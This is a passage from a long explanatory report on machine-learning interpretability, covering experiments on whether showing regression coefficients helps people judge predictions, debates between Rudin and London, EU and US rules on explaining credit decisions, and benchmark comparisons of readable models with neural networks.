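The comparison in the second row leaves out half of the participants who used a model. Among all model users, those who saw the coefficients followed the model slightly less than those who didn't in the first experiment and slightly more in the third, by about 0.15 standard deviations each time. Having a model at all had a much larger effect, improving people's estimates of typical prices in the first experiment by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with the control group.

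### Why visible coefficients made errors harder to correct

In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients stayed about \$37,000 closer to the model's absurd price for the apartment with three bathrooms than people who did not. The researchers had expected them to be better at noticing that the price was absurd. Those who saw the two-input formula gave an average estimate of \$1.48 million, almost the same as the model's.

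Results were less consistent for the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Seeing the coefficients made no clear difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw them gave estimates further from the actual selling price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the coefficients may have distracted people from the apartment itself, so that fewer noticed its odd layout. Second, people who could simulate the formula guessed a high number for its prediction, and that number was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which may have pulled their own estimate in the right direction.

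The third experiment fits this account. Participants had to make their own estimate for each apartment before they saw the model, and the harm from visible coefficients disappeared. This experiment also no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, but neither did the fourth, and there the harm returned. The early estimate is therefore the more likely reason for the improvement, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to experiments.

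In the fourth experiment, the message removed the difference for the apartment of 726 square feet. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the difference fell from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16. By a rough calculation, the change for the first apartment is too large to be chance, but chance could explain the change for the second. Overall, the message also moved people's estimates further below the model's high predictions, by about a third of a standard deviation for each apartment.

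In a pilot study, participants who had seen the two-input formula at work gave first estimates for new apartments that were close to its predictions, before they saw those predictions. They had probably learned the formula's prices per bathroom and per square foot. This would help them with typical apartments, but they would also learn the formula's mistakes.

The researchers designed the unusual apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the bathroom term was too large for a small apartment. Participants didn't benefit from the formula in this way. The researchers had time to study it and were looking for a weakness, while participants were estimating one price after another. Coefficients may therefore be more useful when used to check a model before anyone relies on it than when shown beside each prediction.

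### Limits of the experiments and later studies

The participants were not property experts, were paid a flat amount regardless of accuracy, and all worked on one kind of task. The "black box" was also a linear regression, but with its coefficients hidden. Participants could learn from a few examples how a bathroom affected its predictions, because the effect was the same for every apartment. In a neural network, the effect could differ between apartments.

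People with the two-input model also knew six facts about each apartment that the model did not use. The published version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* compares this to the "broken leg problem" from research on decision-making. A model may predict very well who will go to the cinema this week, but anyone who knows that someone has just broken a leg should ignore its prediction for that person. Some participants may have departed from the two-input model's predictions because they thought it left out something important.

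There is less evidence about professionals. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which data scientists overtrusted and misused two tools, one that fits generalised additive models and one that calculates SHAP values. Technical training therefore doesn't reliably prevent misplaced trust, even when the model is readable.

Later experiments have mostly compared ways of explaining a prediction, such as showing the user similar past cases. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but that people who received them relied more on wrong advice. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, describes an earlier study by Chen and others in which examples were the only explanations that improved people's overall performance, with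 both tabular data and text. Both findings can be true, because examples may help in enough cases to outweigh the extra errors that people accept. The findings show that a researcher can't infer better decisions from a rating of how clear an explanation is.

None of these studies gave one group a regression and another a neural network to see whose trust was better placed. The apartment experiments varied whether participants could see a regression's coefficients. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) uses a generalised additive model that predicts bicycle rentals and has curves participants can see. Slack and others compared a regression with a network, but they tested whether people could calculate the output rather than whether they knew when to believe it.

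### How well people answer questions about formulas

To judge a formula, people must first be able to work out what it does. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) measured this ability with an online survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, arithmetic, powers, roots, sines and cosines. Each of 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions, giving 2,672 answers.

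Half of the questions tested simulatability. For example, respondents had to choose the value closest to

$$\frac{5x_1 + 1}{\cos(x_2 - 3.14)}$$

when $x_1$ is 8 and $x_2$ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the denominator is about −1, so the answer is −41. The other questions were about decomposability, such as whether a formula stays within bounds as one variable changes. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

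The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, and fitted a regression to predict the result as a percentage:

$$79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_s - 4.5\,n_c .$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula, and $n_o$ is the number of operations alone. $n_s$ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as cosines, and $n_c$ is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another, as in the sine of a square root.

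The clinic's blood pressure regression has two variables, three constants and four operations, so its score is $79.1 - 1.8 - 2.0 = 75.3$. Adding another input would lower the score by 1.8 points, because it would add a variable, a coefficient, a multiplication and an addition. Replacing an input with its cosine would lower it by 4.1 points. This suggests that an unfamiliar operation makes a short formula harder to understand than another linear term would.

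The scoring formula explains only about half of the variation in the scores, with an average error of 26%, so small differences in score between formulas mean little. It also can't be extended to large models, because it would give a regression with a hundred inputs a negative score. Virgolin and colleagues recruited students and researchers at their own institutes and people who follow mathematics online, so the general public would probably do worse. The variables had no names, so the survey measured only whether people understood a formula's structure.

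Multiplying correctness by confidence also hides overconfidence. A group that is always right but only half confident gets the same score as a group that is right half the time and fully confident, even though the second group is far more likely to accept a bad prediction.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical treatment or prison, instead of explaining a black box afterwards. She pointed out that such an explanation is itself a second model. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If the two agree in only 90% of cases, one person in ten may receive an explanation that predicts a different decision from the one the black box made.

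The explanation can also contain mistakes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that, for numerical predictions, the standard software for LIME's local linear models stores two copies of the coefficients with opposite signs. An analyst who reads the more obvious copy gets the direction of every effect backwards. A regression has only one set of coefficients and computes its predictions directly from them.

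Rudin also argued that decision-makers often have to combine a prediction with facts that the model doesn't include. A judge who knows how serious a crime was needs to know whether a risk score already includes that, because otherwise the judge might count it twice. A list of inputs partly solves this problem for a network too, but it doesn't show how much weight each input received.

The main reply is that explanations of a black box can be good enough. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tested how much information explanations convey by using them to build a new predictor of the outcome. A predictor built from SHAP values reached an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.900 for a generalised additive model fitted directly to the outcome and 0.917 for the black box. A user could therefore keep the more accurate black box and still learn nearly as much about the task in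 general as from the additive model. But the AUC is an average over many cases, so this result doesn't show that the explanation for any one defendant or patient is correct.

Another reply to Rudin is that users don't always need an approximate explanation. A bank can change an applicant's income, rerun the network and see exactly how the output changes. Rudin's argument is strongest when nobody knows in advance which changes to try. Her argument also depends on whether a readable model can be about as accurate as the black box, since a less accurate model in a hospital can lead to deaths.

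### London's case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors can justifiably rely on a model without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors are justified in using these medicines because there is evidence that they work. Many treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a good trial.

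On this view, requiring a readable model when it is less accurate would harm patients for the sake of an understanding that doctors often don't have anyway. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar position in 2021, arguing that people can justifiably trust an opaque algorithm if the process that produces its results is reliable. They would establish that reliability through testing, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures.

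The apartment experiments give London some support. "Each bathroom is worth \$350,000" is easy to understand and sounds reasonable for Manhattan, and people who saw it were worse at rejecting a bad prediction. The suppressor variables and reversed signs described earlier are further reasons not to assume that a clear formula describes the world correctly.

However, a drug trial tests more than most evaluations of a model do. Researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare what happens to the two groups. An AUC measures only how well a model ranks past cases. An equivalent trial of a model would let some doctors use it, withhold it from others and compare the health of the two groups' patients.

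### What happens when the setting changes

The pneumonia models in which asthma appeared to lower the risk of death show why this difference matters. Such a model would have passed any test on past records and endangered patients only once it was in use. A controlled trial might have revealed the danger, but only by harming patients. A doctor who could read the model could have corrected it beforehand.

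A model can also become less reliable when it is used at a new hospital, as with the X-ray networks that used the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Someone who bases trust on reliability can reasonably answer that tests at the original hospitals justified trust only there, just as a trial in adults doesn't justify giving a medicine to infants. But users then have to test the model again in each new setting.

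Such tests need many cases with known outcomes, especially to rule out rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous errors in 300 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

A model with a readable formula still needs new tests. If apartment prices rise by 20%, the coefficient for bathrooms stays at \$350,000, and nothing in the formula shows that it is out of date. An analyst can find this error only by comparing predictions with recent sales. Similarly, a doctor can't tell from a coefficient that another hospital records a diagnosis differently.

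Tests therefore justify trust in either kind of model, but only for settings like the tested one. A readable model has an advantage when someone knows how a new setting differs, because they can look for the terms that depend on the difference. The advantage is greatest when a failure would do serious harm and past data can't reveal it, as in the asthma example. It is small when outcomes are known quickly and errors do little harm.

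### The right to an explanation in the European Union

People affected by a prediction usually can't test the model themselves, so some laws require the organisation using it to explain its decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice set out what this right means for credit scores.

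A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her little except that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". But the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

A court in Vienna appointed an expert to decide what information the company had to give her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. A person would need little else to recalculate a score by hand.

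The EU's Court of Justice, by contrast, held that a person has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough.

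The ruling therefore doesn't require a readable model. A company could meet the suggested standard with a neural network by changing one input at a time and reporting the results. Publishing a regression also doesn't automatically satisfy the law, since a customer may not understand a table of coefficients.

Companies also can't rely on a general claim of secrecy. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

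The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court had already ruled in a 2023 case about the German company SCHUFA that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The firm says this largely prevents a scoring company from avoiding the right by arguing that it only calculates a number and that its client makes the decision.

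### Refusal notices in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "Your score was too low" isn't specific enough. The lender doesn't have to describe the model or say what would have changed the result.

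The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), explained in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that this duty applies to complex models, and that lenders owe applicants specific reasons whatever technology they use. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick a reason from the official sample form if it wasn't the real one.

The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and a list by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) includes the second. Lenders must still give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it, but they have less official guidance on how to do so when they use a neural network.

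Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none about refusal notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the rules by using a neutral-looking criterion that disproportionately excluded a protected group. A readable model can still reveal such a criterion, but the criterion's unequal effect alone no longer breaches the regulation.

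### What a scorecard can supply

Lenders have long used scorecards, which give points for each answer on an application and compare the total with a cut-off. The loan formula from earlier in the report works this way. It adds 5 points for a steady income, 3 for owning a home and 2 for savings, then subtracts 4 for a missed payment and another 3 for every applicant. It approves applicants who score zero or more.

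Suppose an applicant owns a home and has savings, but has no steady income and has missed a payment. The total is $3 + 2 - 4 - 3 = -2$, so the bank refuses the loan. A steady income would raise the total to 3, and a clean payment record would raise it to 2. Either change alone would reverse the decision, and the Court of Justice suggested that this kind of information could be enough.

The bank also has to decide which reasons to list as the main ones in an American refusal notice. The applicant lost 5 points for lacking a steady income and 4 for the missed payment, compared with the best possible answers. But the official commentary on Regulation B also allows the bank to compare the applicant with average applicants. Suppose that 60% of all applicants have a steady income and 10% have missed a payment.

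| Reason | Points lost against the best answer | Points lost against the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| No steady income | 5 | $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ |
| Missed payment | 4 | $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ |

The missed payment is now the more important reason. So even a scorecard has no single correct ranking of reasons, but anyone can check the ranking once the bank says which comparison it used. For a network, the bank would also have to choose an attribution method, and different methods can give different results for which inputs mattered at all.

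An applicant can't tell from a scorecard whether the payment was really missed, or whether 4 points is a fair penalty for missing it, which depends on how often similar borrowers failed to repay. In the European Union, the applicant can check the payment record through a separate right to see the personal data behind the decision, whatever kind of model the bank uses.

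## What simple models cost in accuracy

A readable model is a poor choice for a hospital if it misses many sick patients whom a neural network would have identified. The choice therefore depends on how much less accurate the readable model is, and researchers disagree about whether it is usually less accurate at all.

According to *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023), an analyst who chooses a logistic regression or a generalised additive model "typically loses predictive performance". Rudin argued that this loss is not typical for tables of meaningful variables. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) summarises her argument that readable models can perform about as well as black boxes if analysts prepare the data well, and that errors in readable models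 are easier to find and fix, which can improve accuracy further.

We can expect simple models to lose some accuracy because a neural network with enough hidden units can compute any linear formula and many other functions. The best possible network therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best linear formula. It may not do better on new data, because a flexible model can also fit accidents of the training data, especially when there are few cases.

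### Breiman's two cultures

The dispute goes back to *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, which the statistician Leo Breiman published in 2001. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs into outcomes. Statisticians in the first culture assume a form for what happens inside the box, such as a linear formula plus random noise. They then estimate its parameters and use them to draw conclusions about nature. Those in the second culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that predicts the outcomes, and judge it by its accuracy on new cases.

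Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought this had led them to questionable conclusions. If a formula describes nature badly, its coefficients describe only the formula. He also thought accuracy usually required complexity. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

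Breiman also pointed out that many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. For example, there are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a regression, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman saw this as a problem for the first culture, because each formula implies a different account of how nature works. Rudin later used the same fact to support readable models, reasoning that if many models are nearly as accurate as the best one, some of them are probably simple.

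### How the same gap can look small or large

Researchers disagree partly because they measure the gap in accuracy differently. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. His measure was essentially the completeness described earlier, but it used the error of the best complex model instead of the lowest possible error.

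Suppose that on some task, always giving the most common answer is wrong 40% of the time, a simple model is wrong 13% of the time, and the best network is wrong 10% of the time. The simple model achieves $27/30 = 90\%$ of the network's reduction in errors, but it also makes 30% more errors than the network. The 90% figure is more relevant to a scientist who wants to know how much of a pattern a formula has captured, and the 30% figure is more relevant to a hospital that has to deal with the errors.

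### Readable models compared with each other

The loss in accuracy also depends on which readable model an analyst chooses. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared nine readable methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. It included no unrestricted deep networks, so its results show which readable models do best but not how much less accurate they are than such networks.

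For numerical outcomes, the researchers measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model predicts. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first. Like the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, it is a generalised additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees and can add terms for pairs of inputs. Symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas, was in the second group, but the difference between its scores and the EBM's was not statistically significant. Ordinary linear regression was in the lowest group.

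The ranking was fairly predictable. Linear models did worse where relationships were curved, and the methods performed similarly where a single input was closely related to the outcome. The ranking mostly held when the researchers tested the models on a range of outcomes left out of training, although regressions with squares and products of the inputs dropped in rank.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM had only a slight advantage, and most other methods had overlapping scores. Dataset properties such as size didn't reliably predict which method would do best, so an analyst with such a task has to try several.

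### Comparisons that include neural networks

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on the same data, covering 430 datasets. They found that neither was consistently better on the three most common measures, which included $R^2$ and the AUC. Networks tended to have an advantage on datasets with more cases and more inputs, but this advantage was smaller in recent studies.

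Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven generalised additive models against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 model runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. Interpretable models may still be less accurate in some cases.

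A larger benchmark, *TabArena* (2025), did find a consistent gap. Its organisers selected its 51 datasets from 1,053, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026). It rates methods on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means that a method should win ten out of eleven comparisons. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a model's error, averaged over the datasets. The table shows tuned models, and each entry combines several versions of one method. The last column converts improvability into an AUC for a hypothetical dataset on which the best method reaches 0.90.

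| Method | Elo | Improvability | Illustrative AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (RealMLP) | 1,569 | 6.4% | 0.893 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 1,532 | 8.3% | 0.891 |
| Additive model (EBM) | 1,292 | 14.4% | 0.883 |
| Linear model | 919 | 30.6% | 0.856 |

Boosted trees add together many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They use named inputs but are usually too large for a person to follow.

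The network leads the additive model by 277 points, so it should win about 83% of comparisons, but typically by a small margin. By a rough calculation from the average figures, replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves and pair terms closes about three quarters of the gap in error between it and the network. An analyst can therefore avoid much of the linear model's extra error with a model that is still readable.

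Tuning may explain why the network did better here than in the review by Doohan and colleagues. Training and tuning the network took 6,565 seconds per 1,000 rows of data. An EBM with standard settings took five seconds and had an improvability of 16.0%, only slightly worse than the tuned version. Researchers who fit one network in an applied study may not reach the accuracy that *TabArena* measured.

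### Networks trained before they see the data

Since 2025 the highest scores on *TabArena* have come from networks such as TabPFN. Their developers train them on very large numbers of artificial tables generated from randomly chosen causal relationships. The analyst gives such a network the whole training table and the new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without changing its parameters.

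*TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports an Elo rating of 1,866 and an improvability of 7.0% for its network, compared with 1,631 and 11.0% for TabPFN-3, which came out a few months earlier. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the leading network's rating works out to 1,998. Ratings from different editions are only roughly comparable because the set of competing methods changes. But the best methods have clearly improved, so the additive model's gap is probably larger now than the 14.4% in the table.

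These networks are also harder to interpret than an ordinary network, because the prediction for one patient depends directly on the records of all the patients in the table, and the network's parameters contain nothing specific to the clinic's data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao et al., 2026) cites a study of these networks' internal workings, which found that networks with different designs make their final predictions by fairly simple comparisons between similar rows. If that is right, a physician could at least ask which earlier patients influenced a prediction most. But the network's measure of similarity would still depend on internal variables that nobody has named.

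### Evidence from medicine and genetics

Medical studies have often found simple regressions to be about as accurate as neural networks. In 2001 Daniel Sargent reviewed 28 comparisons of the two on medical data. Neural networks did better in ten, regression did better in four, and the results were similar in the other 14. Neural networks did not outperform regression in any of the eight studies with more than 5,000 patients.

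In 2019, Evangelia Christodoulou and others reviewed 71 more recent studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning methods, including neural networks, random forests and single trees. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero, but with considerable uncertainty. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the other methods' average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.71 to 0.78. In the 137 comparisons with a high risk of bias, the machine learning methods did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Careless testing therefore probably explains some of the reported advantage of complex models.

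A comparison from genetics is more surprising because the networks had far more data to learn from. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well deep networks predict what happens in a cell when researchers switch on certain genes. Five of the seven models were built on networks already trained on data from very large numbers of cells. In one dataset, researchers had switched on 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models were trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict how switching on each remaining pair would change the activity of other genes.

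The simplest useful baseline adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{change from A and B} = \text{change from A} + \text{change from B} .$$

This formula has no parameters to fit, yet all the networks had larger errors. By definition, it can't predict how two genes influence each other's effects, but the networks were no better at identifying such interactions than a baseline that predicted no change.

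The result depends partly on how researchers measure errors. Miller and others argued in a preprint later in 2025 that common measures favor predictions close to the average response, and that networks do beat uninformative baselines on better-calibrated measures. The 2025 comparison therefore shows that a large network can do worse than simple addition on a task for which its developers had recommended it, but not that these networks learned nothing. Similarly, the two-input aftershock formula matched a network with 13,451 parameters.

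### When additive models fail completely

An additive model can't represent an effect that depends on several inputs together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models lose accuracy on datasets dominated by complex interactions but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

In an extreme case, a light is on when an odd number of three switches is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the others. Knowing the position of one switch, or even two, still leaves an even chance that the light is on. An additive model with curves and pair terms can therefore do no better than guess. If $s$ is the number of switches that are up, a network with three hidden units gives the right answer every time:

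$$\hat{y} = [s]_+ - 2\,[s-1]_+ + 2\,[s-2]_+ .$$

For $s = 0, 1, 2, 3$ the result is 0, 1, 0, 1. A decision tree with eight branches would also be right every time and easy to read, so a different readable model can sometimes avoid the loss of accuracy.

The benchmark results suggest that interactions this strong are rare in real tables. Laub and colleagues developed a model for insurance prices that adds the outputs of separate small networks, one for each input and one for each selected pair of inputs. An actuary can plot each network's output as a curve or a surface, so nobody has to interpret the hidden units. In their tests, this model was usually more accurate than the alternatives, including ordinary black-box models. Developers often get good results for their own methods, so independent tests would be stronger evidence. But the design shows that a model containing neural networks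 can still be decomposable.

An analyst who uses only inputs that people understand may also lose some accuracy. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how well they understood the inputs in two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers. From the ten most useful inputs in each dataset, they kept the five that people understood best and compared the results with those for the five most useful. They report that accuracy remained high. However, the raters were not necessarily the people who would use the explanations.

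### Pixels, sound and words

In all these comparisons, someone had already measured meaningful variables, but raw images, sound and text don't come with such variables. A pixel's value is the brightness at one point, which means very little without the pixels around it. If a patient stands two centimetres further to the left for a chest X-ray, a pixel that showed a rib may now show lung tissue, so a regression coefficient for that pixel has no medical meaning even though it is clearly defined.

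A regression that adds up the separate effects of pixels can't reliably detect even an edge. Two neighbouring pixels form an edge when exactly one of them is bright, so the effect of brightening one depends on the other, as with two switches that control one light. A neural network can combine the two pixels in its first layer, combine edges into shapes in the next layers, and use the shapes to make its prediction.

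The same difficulty occurs with sound and text. A digital recording stores air pressure tens of thousands of times per second. Shifting a pure tone by half a cycle reverses the sign of every value, but the tone sounds the same. In text, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a regression on word counts makes the same prediction for both.

Simple models can be much less accurate than neural networks. In 1998, Yann LeCun and others compared methods of reading handwritten digits from small images. A linear classifier that used the pixels as inputs misread 12% of the digits, while their neural network, LeNet-5, misread about 1%. This gap is far larger than the typical gap on tabular data.

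### Reducing an image to a few measurements

A person can prepare images for a regression by first measuring something in them. This makes the inputs meaningful but discards most of the image. Suppose a simplified X-ray has ten by ten pixels, each bright or dark, and shows one bright spot in the lung. A radiologist measures the spot's area as 12 pixels. More than $10^{15}$ different images have exactly 12 bright pixels, and a regression on area gives the same prediction for all of them.

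A doctor might worry more about a spiky spot than a compact one, so the radiologist also measures the length of the spot's edge in pixel widths.

| Shape of the spot | Area | Edge length | Greatest width or height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact block, 3 by 4 pixels | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Block of 2 by 2 pixels with four spikes, each 2 pixels long | 12 | 24 | 6 |
| Thin strand of 10 pixels with 2 more along one side | 12 | 24 | 10 |

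The edge length distinguishes the compact block from the spot with spikes. But the thin strand, which might be a blood vessel, has the same area and edge length as the spot with spikes, so a regression on these two measurements would give both the same risk. Adding the greatest width or height as a third measurement would separate them.

Each improvement requires someone to know what to measure. If radiologists know which properties of a spot matter, a few measurements may capture nearly all the useful information, and a regression may be about as accurate as a network. Otherwise, that information may be lost before anyone fits the model. For example, no researcher could have listed the measurements that allow a network to recognise a patient's race from an X-ray. A concept bottleneck model automates the measuring, but people still have to choose the concepts.

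The measurement itself can be hard to follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes how astronomers combine data from radio telescopes around the world into an image of a black hole and then estimate quantities such as its mass and spin. These quantities have clear names and physical meanings. But for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, the estimates depend on simulations of hot gas, and researchers don't fully understand why those simulations succeed or fail. The paper argues that astronomers can still rely on such opaque methods if other methods provide independent checks.

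### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression is meant to make a formula more accurate without making it long. The computer searches for the form of the formula as well as its coefficients. It starts with many random formulas, fits their constants and keeps those with small errors. It then changes parts of these formulas or swaps parts between them, and repeats the process thousands of times.

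The clinic's average blood pressures at five ages, for which a straight line left a U-shaped pattern of residuals, show how such a search chooses between formulas. It might find these three, with errors measured against the averages:

| Formula for blood pressure | Number of symbols | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $130$ | 1 | 139.2 |
| $90 + 0.8 \times \text{age}$ | 5 | 11.2 |
| $118 + 0.02 \times (\text{age} - 30)^2$ | 8 | 0 |

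Each step adds a few symbols and greatly reduces the error, so the third formula is a reasonable choice. With real data, longer formulas also reduce the error slightly by fitting noise. The software therefore penalizes length or reports the best formula of each length.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible formulas. With one input, one adjustable constant and the four basic operations, there are 5,120 ways to write a formula with three operations and about 36 trillion ways to write one with ten, although many are equivalent. A practical search can't try them all, so it may miss the best formula, and two searches may find different ones.

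In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind other readable methods on larger ones, and giving it more time didn't help. The researchers suspect that its preference for short, readable formulas was too strict for it to capture the finer patterns in large datasets, which made it less accurate.

### Extracting a formula from a trained network

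Researchers can also train a network and then search for a formula that reproduces its predictions. The network can supply predictions for any input, without the noise in the original data. If the network computes its prediction in separate steps, researchers can look for a short formula for each step instead of one long formula for the whole network.

Miles Cranmer and others used this approach in 2020 with graph networks, which are suited to objects that influence one another. For each pair of objects, the network computes a list of numbers called a message. It then adds up the messages each object receives and uses the sum to make a prediction about that object. If the objects are particles, the messages can represent forces.

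"Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases" (Cranmer et al., 2020) describes a graph network trained to predict the density of matter at each dark matter halo in a simulated universe from the properties of neighbouring halos. Cranmer and his colleagues then used symbolic regression to turn the network into a formula. To test both on unfamiliar cases, they repeated the training without the densest fifth of the halos. On the halos used for training, the network was more accurate, with an average error of 0.063 compared with 0.081 for the formula. On the excluded halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089.

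The method failed when the researchers let each of the network's messages contain many more numbers than are needed to describe a force. In simulations of particles that attract or repel each other, the network still learned to predict how the particles would move, but its messages bore almost no linear relation to the true forces, and symbolic regression couldn't recover the force law from them. As with the hidden units of other networks, nothing in the training made the messages match a recognisable quantity.

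Limiting each message to one number per dimension (two in two dimensions, three in three) solved the problem in most of the simulations. The researchers could then recover familiar laws, such as a force that falls with the square of the distance. But they had built into the network their prior knowledge that the particles interacted in pairs and that a force has one component for each dimension. For a task such as recognising pneumonia in an X-ray, nobody knows what the corresponding restriction would be, or whether a short formula exists.
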